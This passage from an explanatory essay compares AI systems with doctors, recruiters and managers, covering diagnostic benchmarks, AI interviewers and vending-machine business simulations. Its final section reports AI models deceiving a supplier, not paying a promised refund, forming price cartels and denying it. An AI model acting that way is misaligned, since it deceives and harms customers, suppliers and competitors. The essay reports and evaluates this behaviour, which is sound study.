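One published transcript shows how much can depend on these invented results. Microsoft's researchers gave MAI-DxO the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling on the day the journal published it. After several rounds of questions, the system's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can scar many organs, and it ordered a blood test. The gatekeeper made up a normal result. The system then changed its leading diagnosis to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells build up in the tissues,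 and ordered a biopsy and X-rays of the leg bones. The gatekeeper made up those results too, and both closely fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. In a hospital, a biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or be ambiguous, but in SDBench anyone who thinks of the right test is likely to get a clear answer. The same rule applies to the doctors, but it helps whichever side orders more tests.

Nori and colleagues checked both models that run the test. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none had given the diagnosis away. The judge ran on o3, an OpenAI model that also powered the main version of MAI-DxO, so it might have given higher scores to answers written in its own style. To check its grading, other physicians graded 56 of the AI's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the judge on only five, and in four of those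 they thought its grading was too strict. Their grades make bias in the judge an unlikely explanation for a large gap between the AI and the doctors.

### One model in five roles

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the last checks the panel's work for errors. After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

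DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a case from the Science study in which this helped. A patient had months of falls, weak legs and bruising, along with bleeding gums and lost teeth. Working alone, GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, focused on nerve disease, ordered a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. With the panel, the system connected the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It named scurvy as the likely cause, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis.

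On average, though, the panel added only a little accuracy to the strongest models. In the preprint, o3 solved 78.6% of the cases alone and 81.9% with the standard panel, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 solved 78.9% alone and 83.2% with the panel. Weaker models gained more, and the average improvement across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, likewise attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models and reports the best results with GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5. Most of the lead over doctors therefore comes from the language model. The panel helped the strong models most clearly by making them order fewer expensive tests.

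### Doctors without a search engine

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper by text chat and made 764 diagnoses, of which 19.9% were correct. The best physician diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, and the most accurate version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% correctly.

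Nori and colleagues had told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because they wanted to measure what doctors could do by themselves. The journal's cases are online, so a doctor who typed in the symptoms might have found the published answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, so a doctor using one might have been passing on a language model's opinion.

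That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it isn't how doctors work. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks, search engines or AI to turn to. A closed-book test also affects the two sides differently, even under the same rule. A language model has already been trained on a huge amount of medical writing, while a family doctor who last read about Erdheim-Chester disease as a student would normally look it up. A textbook would have let the doctors do so without giving them access to the published case.

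The pace of the study may have mattered too. The researchers set no time limit per case but asked the physicians to complete as many as they could. They averaged 36 cases at 11.8 minutes each, or about seven hours of difficult diagnosis. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, though with a lot of scatter, so some may have given up early on cases they could have solved with more effort. Hullman and colleagues' warning about unclear instructions applies here, because a doctor trying to finish many cases will decide when to stop differently from one trying to solve each case.

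### Did the AI already know the answers?

The headline comparison also used different sets of cases for the AI and the physicians. The AI's 85.5% covers all 304 cases, while the physicians saw only the 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025. Nori and colleagues had hidden those 56 from the team that developed MAI-DxO until the design was final. The developers had access to the other 248 and could have unintentionally tuned the system to them.

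According to the preprint's appendix, the standard version got 47 of the doctors' 56 cases right (83.9%), compared with 81.9% on the full set. So the mismatch in cases did not inflate the AI's lead, and on identical cases the AI was still 64 points ahead of the average physician.

A more serious worry is that a language model may have read some of the cases during training, despite the journal's paywall, and could recall the solutions instead of working them out. That would be like the doctors looking up the answers, which the ban on search engines was meant to prevent. The 56 recent cases also help address this worry, because most of them appeared after the models' training data ended. If the AI had relied heavily on memory, it should have done worse on these cases, but it did slightly better.

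This is good evidence about o3, but not necessarily about GPT-5 and later models, which learned from newer text and may have already seen cases that were new to o3. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues also explain that the published scores pool the test cases with validation cases, which developers normally use to compare versions of a system. The cleanest check for each new model is its score on cases published after its training ended, but there will never be many of these because they all come from one journal.

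### What references were worth

In response to the complaint about references, the Science study tested physicians with and without them. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that the AI solved 83% of the journal's 304 cases. General physicians solved 22% without references and 36% when they could consult textbooks and online sources.

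Access to references cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47. The AI had been 3.8 times as accurate as the doctors, and was 2.3 times as accurate once they had references. The ratio makes the change look larger because the doctors started from such a low score. The difference in points is more useful to a hospital, which could expect about 47 more correct diagnoses if it sent 100 cases like these to the AI instead of to a generalist with a search engine.

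Neither figure for the doctors suits every purpose. The 22% is too low as an estimate of how a generalist performs at work. The 36% would be too high as a measure of reasoning if some of the doctors found the published case while searching, which was the researchers' original worry. The 36% could also be too low as an estimate of everyday practice, because a doctor who is stuck can ask a colleague.

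The study also included a less exotic set of cases from MIMIC, a database of anonymised hospital records. The benchmark's website describes these cases as closer in form to discharge summaries. DoNews reports that on the records of 325 emergency patients, the AI was right about 80% of the time and physicians about 47%. The AI did about as well as it had on the journal's cases, but the physicians did considerably better, which narrowed the gap to 33 points. Doctors train mainly on the illnesses they will meet most often, so it makes sense that the gap is smaller on these cases.

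### The cost claim depends on the version

The 85% figure and the 20% saving over physicians reported in the preprint's abstract come from different versions of MAI-DxO. King and Nori gave the 85% figure in their announcement and then added that the system reaches the correct diagnosis "more cost-effectively than physicians". The cheaper version is given estimated prices before it orders tests, keeps a running total and can cancel a test. The most accurate version runs several panels separately and has a further panel choose among their answers, and its cost includes every test that any of the panels ordered.

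| Decision-maker | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Preprint, 2025** | | |
| Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| **Science, 2026** | | |
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
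| MAI-DxO without a budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |

In the preprint, the version with 85.5% accuracy cost 2.4 times as much per case as the physicians. In the Science study, the version with 83.2% accuracy cost $705 more than physicians with references. In both studies, the versions with a budget were cheaper and far more accurate than the physicians. The result for the budgeted version in Science could serve as a single fair summary, since it solved 81% of the cases for less than half of what the doctors spent.

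"Cost-effectively" can also refer to the cost of each correct diagnosis. On that measure, even the expensive version in the preprint does better than the doctors, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900. A hospital manager with a fixed budget for tests would care about the first measure, but an insurer that pays for the consequences of wrong diagnoses might care more about the second.

In the Science figures, the version without a budget cost $3,189 more per case than the version with one and was 2.3 percentage points more accurate. That is seven more solved cases out of 304, at roughly $139,000 each. The extra spending could be worthwhile if the disease is curable and kills quickly, but not if the diagnosis wouldn't change the treatment. Part of the difference in accuracy may also be luck, since so few cases separate the two versions.

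These dollar figures are rough, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. They are based on American prices and leave out the time physicians spend writing reports, the patient's travel and the upkeep of machines. They also make questions almost free, since an unbroken run of questions counts as one $300 visit however long it is. That suits an AI that can ask five detailed questions at a time and never gets tired. In one case in the preprint, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. The panel asked about it before ordering tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795, while o3 alone spent $3,431 on brain scans and other tests and got it wrong. A real patient might not have admitted this so readily to a doctor or a chatbot.

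Batching requests also affected the cost comparison. In the main results, the AI could make several requests at once, which the researchers thought was closer to hospital practice, but the physicians' interface took one request at a time. When MAI-DxO was also limited to one request at a time on the same 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. This is the preprint's closest match to the physicians' conditions, and in it the unbudgeted AI cost about a third more than the physicians did.

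### Patients with nothing seriously wrong

Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients in the journal's cases were healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have it. The cases were also chosen for being unusual. A diagnostician who always suspected a rare disease would do well on them, even though a common disease is usually the more likely explanation for a patient's symptoms.

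Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and ten have a serious hidden disease. The doctor finds four of the ten and wrongly suspects serious disease in about ten of the others (1%). An AI finds eight but wrongly suspects it in about 50 of the others (5%). The AI has four fewer misses and 40 more false alarms, so the two do equally well if a false alarm is a tenth as bad as a miss, a break-even loss ratio of 0.1. If a false alarm means another blood test, the AI is probably better. If it means a lung biopsy after weeks of fear, the doctor may be better. A clinic would need to know the AI's false-alarm rate to decide whether to use it, but SDBench cannot show whether that rate is 1%, 5% or 20%.

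The cases from emergency records are closer to ordinary medicine, but they probably don't solve this problem. Hospitals write discharge summaries for patients they admitted, and most people with nothing seriously wrong go home from the emergency department.

The scoring also treats all wrong answers alike. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the right kind of disease with a major error and a 1 means an answer that would probably lead to harmful care, but both count as failures. Saying "I don't know" earns no credit either, even though a doctor who admits it and calls for help may do the patient more good than one who guesses.

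### Generalists, specialists and teams

A generalist would usually call for help with these patients. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complicated cancer, where a family doctor would form a first idea and refer the patient to an oncologist, who would then arrange the advanced tests. In SDBench, the generalist must do all of this work alone, through to the final diagnosis, and fails the case if they can't. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists because the cases range so widely, and they write that no single doctor could reasonably master them all. They leave open whether such an AI should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team.

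A team could do much better than its members. Suppose three doctors each solve 36% of the cases and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three fail is 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 26%, so at least one of them would have the right answer in about 74% of cases. A real team would score lower, because the same cases tend to be hard for everyone and because the others have to recognise the right answer, but it would also include specialists. MAI-DxO's most accurate version already has the advantage of a team, because it pools several panels, while each physician worked alone.

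Even so, the AI outperformed generalists working alone on such cases. On the 56 shared cases, the standard version solved twice as many as the best physician. It kept a large lead when doctors could use references and when the cases came from an emergency department. A family doctor in a remote clinic who has a puzzling patient and no specialist to call has good reason to want a system like this. The evidence is much weaker for a teaching hospital that already has specialists, because none of these tests compared the AI with specialists.

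### From case files to patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al., 2026), also published in Science, moved closer to practice. It tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024. The material included classic training cases and the charts of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department, according to M3 Global Research. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that on early emergency cases, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it 67% of the time, compared with about 50% to 55% for physicians.

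The lead of 12 to 17 points is much smaller than in any of Microsoft's comparisons. Part of the reason may be that o1-preview is an older and weaker model than o3 or GPT-5. Early emergency care also gives even the best diagnostician little information, and the AI could not order the decisive test and get a clear result. With 76 patients, sampling error alone could move the model's 67% by about 11 points in either direction. The result still favours the AI, and it comes from real patients' records rather than teaching cases. But the model was reading what hospital staff had already noticed and written down. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises doctors to use such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

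A correct final diagnosis can also hide weak reasoning. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues scored language models separately on each stage of a case. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could still explain the symptoms. Doctors act on that list early in a patient's care, and they may not test for a dangerous condition that isn't on it. SDBench scores only the final diagnosis, so it would not measure this weakness directly. MAI-DxO's standing list of three candidate diagnoses and its built-in sceptic may partly compensate for it.

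The biggest change comes when the user has no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,298 members of the public one of ten written medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or looking after themselves at home. The researchers randomly assigned them either to get help from one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use any source they liked.

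When the researchers gave the scenarios to the chatbots directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the people without a chatbot. Much of the models' accuracy was lost in the conversations, where some people left out important details and some did not take up a correct suggestion from the chatbot.

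This result is the strongest reason not to treat Microsoft's 83% as a forecast of how well patients would do with such a tool at home. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the trouble real people had. SDBench's gatekeeper is an especially helpful simulated patient, because it has the entire file, answers in clinical language, and never forgets a symptom or misunderstands a question. Nori and colleagues accurately compare the task to extracting information from a medical record, which is very different from talking to someone who is frightened and in pain.

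The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment were models from 2024 that mostly waited for the user to provide information. MAI-DxO asks the questions itself, which might fix part of the problem, since a person who wouldn't think to mention a stomach bypass can still answer a question about past operations. Newer models may also be better at asking questions. Only experiments with real people can show how much such questioning helps.

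In October 2026, according to DoNews, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a feasibility study of AMIE, a medical AI from Google. Ninety-eight patients described their symptoms to AMIE in a text chat at home before a clinic visit, while a physician supervised every conversation live. The patient's own doctor could read the transcript or a summary before the visit. Such a study can show that the arrangement is workable and that patients will use it, but it was not designed to test whether the AI diagnoses better than the doctor.

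Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Emergency patients will interact with the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments, including which patients need care first, with doctors' independent assessments. Microsoft had published no results when DoNews reported on the plan in late October. Many emergency patients turn out to have nothing seriously wrong, so if the researchers include them and follow them up, they could measure the false alarms that the journal's cases leave out.

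## Interviewing job applicants: a randomised field comparison

Most of the comparisons so far used old records or test cases, and the people concerned never met the AI system. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned real job applicants to an AI or a human interviewer. They analysed about 70,000 applications for call-centre jobs in the Philippines. Those interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer, start work and still be employed a month later.

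### How the experiment worked

The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other firms. Between March and June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. Of the 67,056 eligible applications, a random draw sent 40,103 to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The other 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

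The AI agent disclosed at the start of each call that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the recruiters, covering up to 14 topics such as work history, career goals and willingness to work shifts. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer, so the AI replaced recruiters only as interviewers.

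| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

The AI did better even though these percentages include people who never finished the interview. In about 5% of AI interviews the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and in 7% the system failed. On the published counts, the 95% interval for the one-month difference is about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Of PSG's own recruiters, 48% had predicted that the AI's hires would be less likely to stay, and only 13% had predicted that they would be more likely to.

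Among candidates who accepted an offer, including those who never started work, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to stay for a month than those interviewed by humans. Among those who started, 82% stayed for a month in both groups, so the AI's advantage came from getting more people to their first day. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly reports the 6% figure as applying only to candidates who started work.

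### What random assignment settles

Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, even in ways that nobody recorded. If PSG had instead introduced the AI and compared old records, the AI might have interviewed more people who applied at night or already had another offer. Random assignment also avoids much of the selective labels problem, because an employer can count how many lasting hires each interviewer produced per 1,000 applicants without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

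Per 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 8.0 more hires who stayed for a month than human interviews did, and about 2.4 more wasted offers, meaning offers to people who didn't stay that long. If the interviewer doesn't affect how long a given person would stay, then, by the same reasoning as in the Dane County bail trial, 8.0 more lasting hires means 8.0 fewer misses, or people turned away who would have stayed. The break-even ratio is therefore 8.0 ÷ 2.4, or about 3.3, so the AI does better unless a wasted offer is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a miss. However, about 1.9 of the 2.4 extra wasted offers went to people who started the job and then left, and these are more costly because training has already begun.

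Random assignment doesn't show which part of the new procedure made the difference. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while recruiters in the AI group judged interviews they had taken no part in. No group had one recruiter conduct the interview and another make the decision. Some of the gain might therefore come from separating interviewing from deciding, which a company could do without AI.

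Judging by the transcripts, human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed to meet some requirement, compared with about 7% for the AI. Half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten topics, against a quarter of the recruiters'. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the AI's advantage mainly to consistency. Recruiters each interview in their own way, so some of the differences between applicants' interviews reflect the recruiter. Using a single AI agent reduces that noise.

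Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted, and they scored those slightly higher, at 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. The people who started work after an AI interview were just as likely to stay a month as those who started after a human one. Recruiters may have been more lenient, but leniency alone should have led to weaker hires.

### Beyond the employer's own measures

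PSG judges its hiring by job starts and one-month retention. These measures make sense in an industry where, by some American estimates, up to 60% of workers leave each year. A client whose customers deal with the new employees by phone may care more about how well they do the work. The 2026 version reports no decline in the productivity of hired workers, which is reassuring but isn't evidence of an improvement. *Hiring heroes*, a blog post by Eightfold, which sells its own AI interviewer, describes retention 16% to 18% higher for up to four months. Even four months is too short to show who becomes a good supervisor or who burns out after a year.

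The researchers registered their plan in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025) on the day the application period began, and PSG had no role in the analysis. The paper discloses that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. PSG chose the setting, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that voice AI is probably best suited for now to high-volume, structured roles.

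Jabarian and Henkel estimated costs instead of taking them from PSG's accounts. At Philippine wages, they put a human interview at $2.48 and an AI interview at $1.30, $2.06 or $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. Setting up the AI system would add $10,000. The savings would cover this cost after about 8,500 interviews at the lowest price and 23,800 at the middle one, but at the highest price an AI interview would cost more than a human one.

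If every applicant has one interview, human interviews cost about $54 for each worker who stays a month. AI interviews cost $38 at the middle price and $56 at the highest, before set-up. The most expensive AI costs 22% more per interview but only about 4% more per worker who stays a month. These figures exclude training, and the AI's cost does not separately count the time recruiters spend reviewing its interviews. That review delayed offers. Among remote applicants who eventually started work, the median wait between interview and offer was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human. The added wait was longer than the time saved in scheduling.

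### Fairness to the people turned away

More than 90% of applicants in both groups received no offer, so how an employer treats the people it rejects affects most of those it interviews. Jabarian and Henkel surveyed applicants about their opinions, and 14% of those invited completed the survey. When rating their willingness to recommend the company on a ten-point scale, the AI group averaged 8.97 and the human group 8.84, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Applicants rated the two processes as about equally fair, though they found the AI less natural to talk to.

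In the AI group, 3.3% of respondents (62 people) said that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% (22 people) in the human group. The difference is statistically significant but based on few reports. It also reflects whether people felt discriminated against, and some may assume that a machine can't be sexist. Testing for discrimination itself would require comparing the offers that equally qualified men and women received.

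Applicants' satisfaction may also depend on knowing that a person will decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites two studies in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved people's opinion of the employer. The AI agent told every applicant that a human would review the interview, so PSG's results don't show how applicants would feel if the AI rejected them by itself.

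Among applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI, perhaps often because it was available immediately. Those who chose the AI had lower average test scores than those who chose a human. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the same experiment. In the model, if employers treat the choice as a clue to ability, employers and strong applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment. If employers ignore the choice, applicants gain and employers lose.

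### Safe candidates and unfamiliar ones

The main outcomes of the PSG experiment don't include the variety of people hired. Even an employer that cares only about finding good workers has a reason to consider variety, because it learns nothing about the kinds of applicants it never tries. Li, Raymond and Bergman (*Hiring as Exploration*, 2025) studied this problem at an earlier stage of hiring, when a large American company chose whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

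They built two algorithms that use an application to estimate how likely the person is to be hired if interviewed. One picks the applicants with the highest estimates. The other adds a bonus when the estimate is uncertain, so it ranks people by how good they could plausibly be. According to HR Dive, the bonus can go to applicants with, for example, an unusual college major, location or work history.

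Suppose a company has interviewed 200 economics graduates and hired 60, or 30%, and has interviewed four music graduates and hired one, or 25%. The safe algorithm picks economists every time, so its estimate for musicians never improves. The exploring algorithm adds one standard error, a measure of how far an estimate might be off, to each group's hiring rate. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for economists and 22 for musicians. The scores are therefore 33% and 47%, so the algorithm picks musicians for the next 20 interviews.

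If only two of the 20 are hired, the musicians' score falls to about 19% and the algorithm goes back to choosing economists. The company has then made two hires instead of the six or so it would have made from 20 economists. If ten are hired, the company gains about four hires, and the musicians' record rises to 11 out of 24, or 46%. If that rate held, interviewing musicians for the next 200 places would produce about 32 more hires than interviewing economists. A manager who judges the algorithms on a single round could easily prefer the safe one, even though the exploring one may do better over several years.

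Li and colleagues estimated these results for the real company:

| Who selects the interviewees | Share eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Safe algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Both algorithms beat the recruiters on hiring, but the safe one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. A company that values both results would do better with the exploring algorithm than with the recruiters. Choosing between the two algorithms is a matter of judgement, because the exploring one has a hiring rate five points lower but provides more variety and information that may help later.

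Unlike the PSG figures, these come from past records, so the researchers had to estimate how applicants would have done if the company had interviewed them. They had a firmer basis for this than the bail researchers, because recruiters saw little beyond the résumés in the data and never met the applicants at this stage. The company also assigned applicants to screeners at random, and comparing strict and lenient screeners gave no sign that recruiters were noticing something missing from the data.

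The target is still a proxy, since "hired" means that the company's interviewers liked the person and the person accepted the offer. The exploring algorithm's learning was also limited, because it received new outcomes only for people the company had interviewed. In simulations where the quality of different groups changed over time, Li and colleagues found that exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively. That supports the long-run argument, but a company would have to use such an algorithm for several years to measure the gain.

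### Interviews that drive applicants away

Newer experiments in technology hiring also found benefits from AI interviews, but with heavy losses of applicants. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first, all 1,108 candidates had completed an AI interview, and recruiters saw either the AI's report or only the résumé and a résumé-based score, decided at random. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports then passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted without one. The second experiment used the AI interview in a live application process and found a similar advantage of 20 percentage points, but with a standard error of 11.8 points, this could be due to chance.

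Only about a quarter of the people invited to the AI interview completed it. The pass rates cover only shortlisted candidates, so a good applicant who gave up doesn't count against the AI. Jabarian and Henkel's figures are stricter here because they include everyone assigned to each interviewer. An employer with 34,000 applications for one job, as in the second micro1 experiment, may not mind losing most of the applicants, but thousands of people had to choose between spending 30 to 40 minutes on the interview and dropping out.

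Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for American technology jobs to different next steps to measure who dropped out. When applicants only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% when they had a live online interview with a person and 40% when they had a one-way interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions. The rates were similar among applicants with résumé scores in the top quarter, at 89%, 70% and 40%. Women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. Most of the loss came from the recorded format, since telling applicants that an AI would judge their answers reduced completion by only about three percentage points, which could be chance.

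Unlike PSG's, the experiment also tested how well AI judges applicants. A commercial AI tool and professional recruiters separately scored the 1,019 completed interviews. A shortlist based on the AI's scores would have included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more applicants from underrepresented minorities. The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a new job, had left unemployment or held a senior post a year later.

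That follow-up is much longer than PSG's, but it relies on LinkedIn profiles, which show whom employers hired, not how well those people worked. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same interview platform, so some applicants may have got their next job partly because the same tool scored them highly again. Even if the AI ranks applicants as well as it appears to, an employer that adopts it together with recorded interviews will have less than half as many applicants to rank and will have lost many of the best ones.

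## Running a business: simulated companies and a real shop

Managers seem easier to evaluate than judges or doctors because businesses keep accounts. In simulations, language models have often earned more than the people they played against. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has also run real shops, which have mostly struggled to make money.

### The car company

In 2024, Hamza Mudassir and three colleagues argued in Harvard Business Review that AI can "mostly" outperform human chief executives. Their evidence came from a computer game in which each player ran a car company. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) explains that the game used real data on pricing, car sales and wider events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The 344 human players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. OpenAI's GPT-4o,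 released that year, played the same game.

Entrepreneur reports that players had to maximise the company's market value while avoiding dismissal by a simulated board for as long as possible. GPT-4o did better than the human players on most business measures, including profitability and market share. But it had committed the company to rapid growth, and after a pandemic-style slump it was fired sooner than the students were. The bank's managers made much the same mistake and were also fired sooner than the students.

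Whether GPT-4o won depends on how much a longer career is worth compared with a more profitable one, which the game didn't specify, and on how often markets crash. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aggressive strategy adds 12% to a company's value in a normal year and halves it in a crash, while a cautious one adds 8% and loses 10%. After nine normal years and one crash, the aggressive company is worth 1.4 times its starting value and the cautious one 1.8 times. After 19 normal years and one crash, the aggressive company is ahead, at 4.3 times against 3.9. Mudassir's own firm designed the game and so chose the number of crashes.

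A later overview from Cambridge Judge Business School attributes GPT-4o's failure to its reliance on past data and quotes the researchers on the need for human intuition and foresight. But the bank managers were human and failed in the same way, which counts against that explanation. Perhaps anyone who had done well by pushing for growth was slow to stop.

It is unclear from the school's account of the experiment whether GPT-4o beat the average player or the best one, which matters a lot with 344 players. GPT-4o is also far behind current models. Mudassir and colleagues concluded that AI should help with planning but could not take over a chief executive's full responsibility. The experiment supports this more cautious claim better than it supports their title.

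### One person, five hours

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a much smaller business to run, a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, sets prices and tells a second AI agent when to restock the machine. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies and estimates how many units of each product customers would buy at a normal price and how sharply sales fall when the price rises. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the final score is the sum of cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its purchase price.

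The human baseline was one person who had never seen the task and played for five hours. Each model had five runs.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Runs that ended above $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |

Sonnet had the best average, o3-mini grew the business more reliably than Sonnet did, and the person's only run was better than the worst run of any model. The last comparison is unfair to the models, as Backlund and Petersson point out, because each model had five runs and so more chances of a disaster. Still, the models failed in ways that a person probably would not. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to restock with goods that had not yet arrived, decided that the business had failed, announced its closure and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

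The runs also differed in length. The person was still selling when the session ended on day 67, while Sonnet's sales continued for 102 days on average and o3-mini's for 86. Over those days, the gains averaged about $17 a day for Sonnet, $5.10 for the person and $4.70 for o3-mini, so o3-mini's small lead over the person disappears.

Sonnet's lead shrinks if the evaluator counts only cash in hand, because Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet and the person had roughly the same amount. In its most successful run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. Valuing the unsold stock at its purchase price assumes that somebody will eventually buy it.

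Vending-Bench 2, its successor, removes that assumption by scoring only the money in the bank after a simulated year. It also adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In February 2026, BusinessDay reported balances of $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached an average of $11,182, according to TechFeed.

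Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses a very different human baseline, Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. By that estimate, Opus 5 reaches 18% of human performance. In the first version of the test, Sonnet, a much weaker model, scored more than two and a half times the human baseline, but that baseline was a beginner who played for an afternoon. The $63,000 is a calculation about ideal play that no one is reported to have achieved. A competent shopkeeper who had practised for a week would probably score somewhere between the two baselines, and an employer would want to compare the AI with that person.

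*AutoVend* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing models with a fixed set of inventory rules. One agent manages 20 machines in places such as factories and campuses, supplies them from a shared warehouse and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than the rules, much as Dawes found that crude formulas could beat experts.

### Earning more by cheating

In Vending-Bench 2, models are told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after one year, BusinessDay reports. Several Claude models took this literally. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, according to Inc. In its end-of-year review, the model listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World, an unofficial site about the models. It also won a 40% discount by telling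 a supplier that it bought only from them, although it had been ordering from competitors.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run vending machines in the same place and can email one another. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel there. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that the model praised its own pricing coordination. Opus 4.6 also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

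A later model, Claude Fable 5, described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then proposed it anyway during the same run. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The quotation is stronger evidence than the count because it shows that the model did not propose price-fixing out of ignorance of the law.

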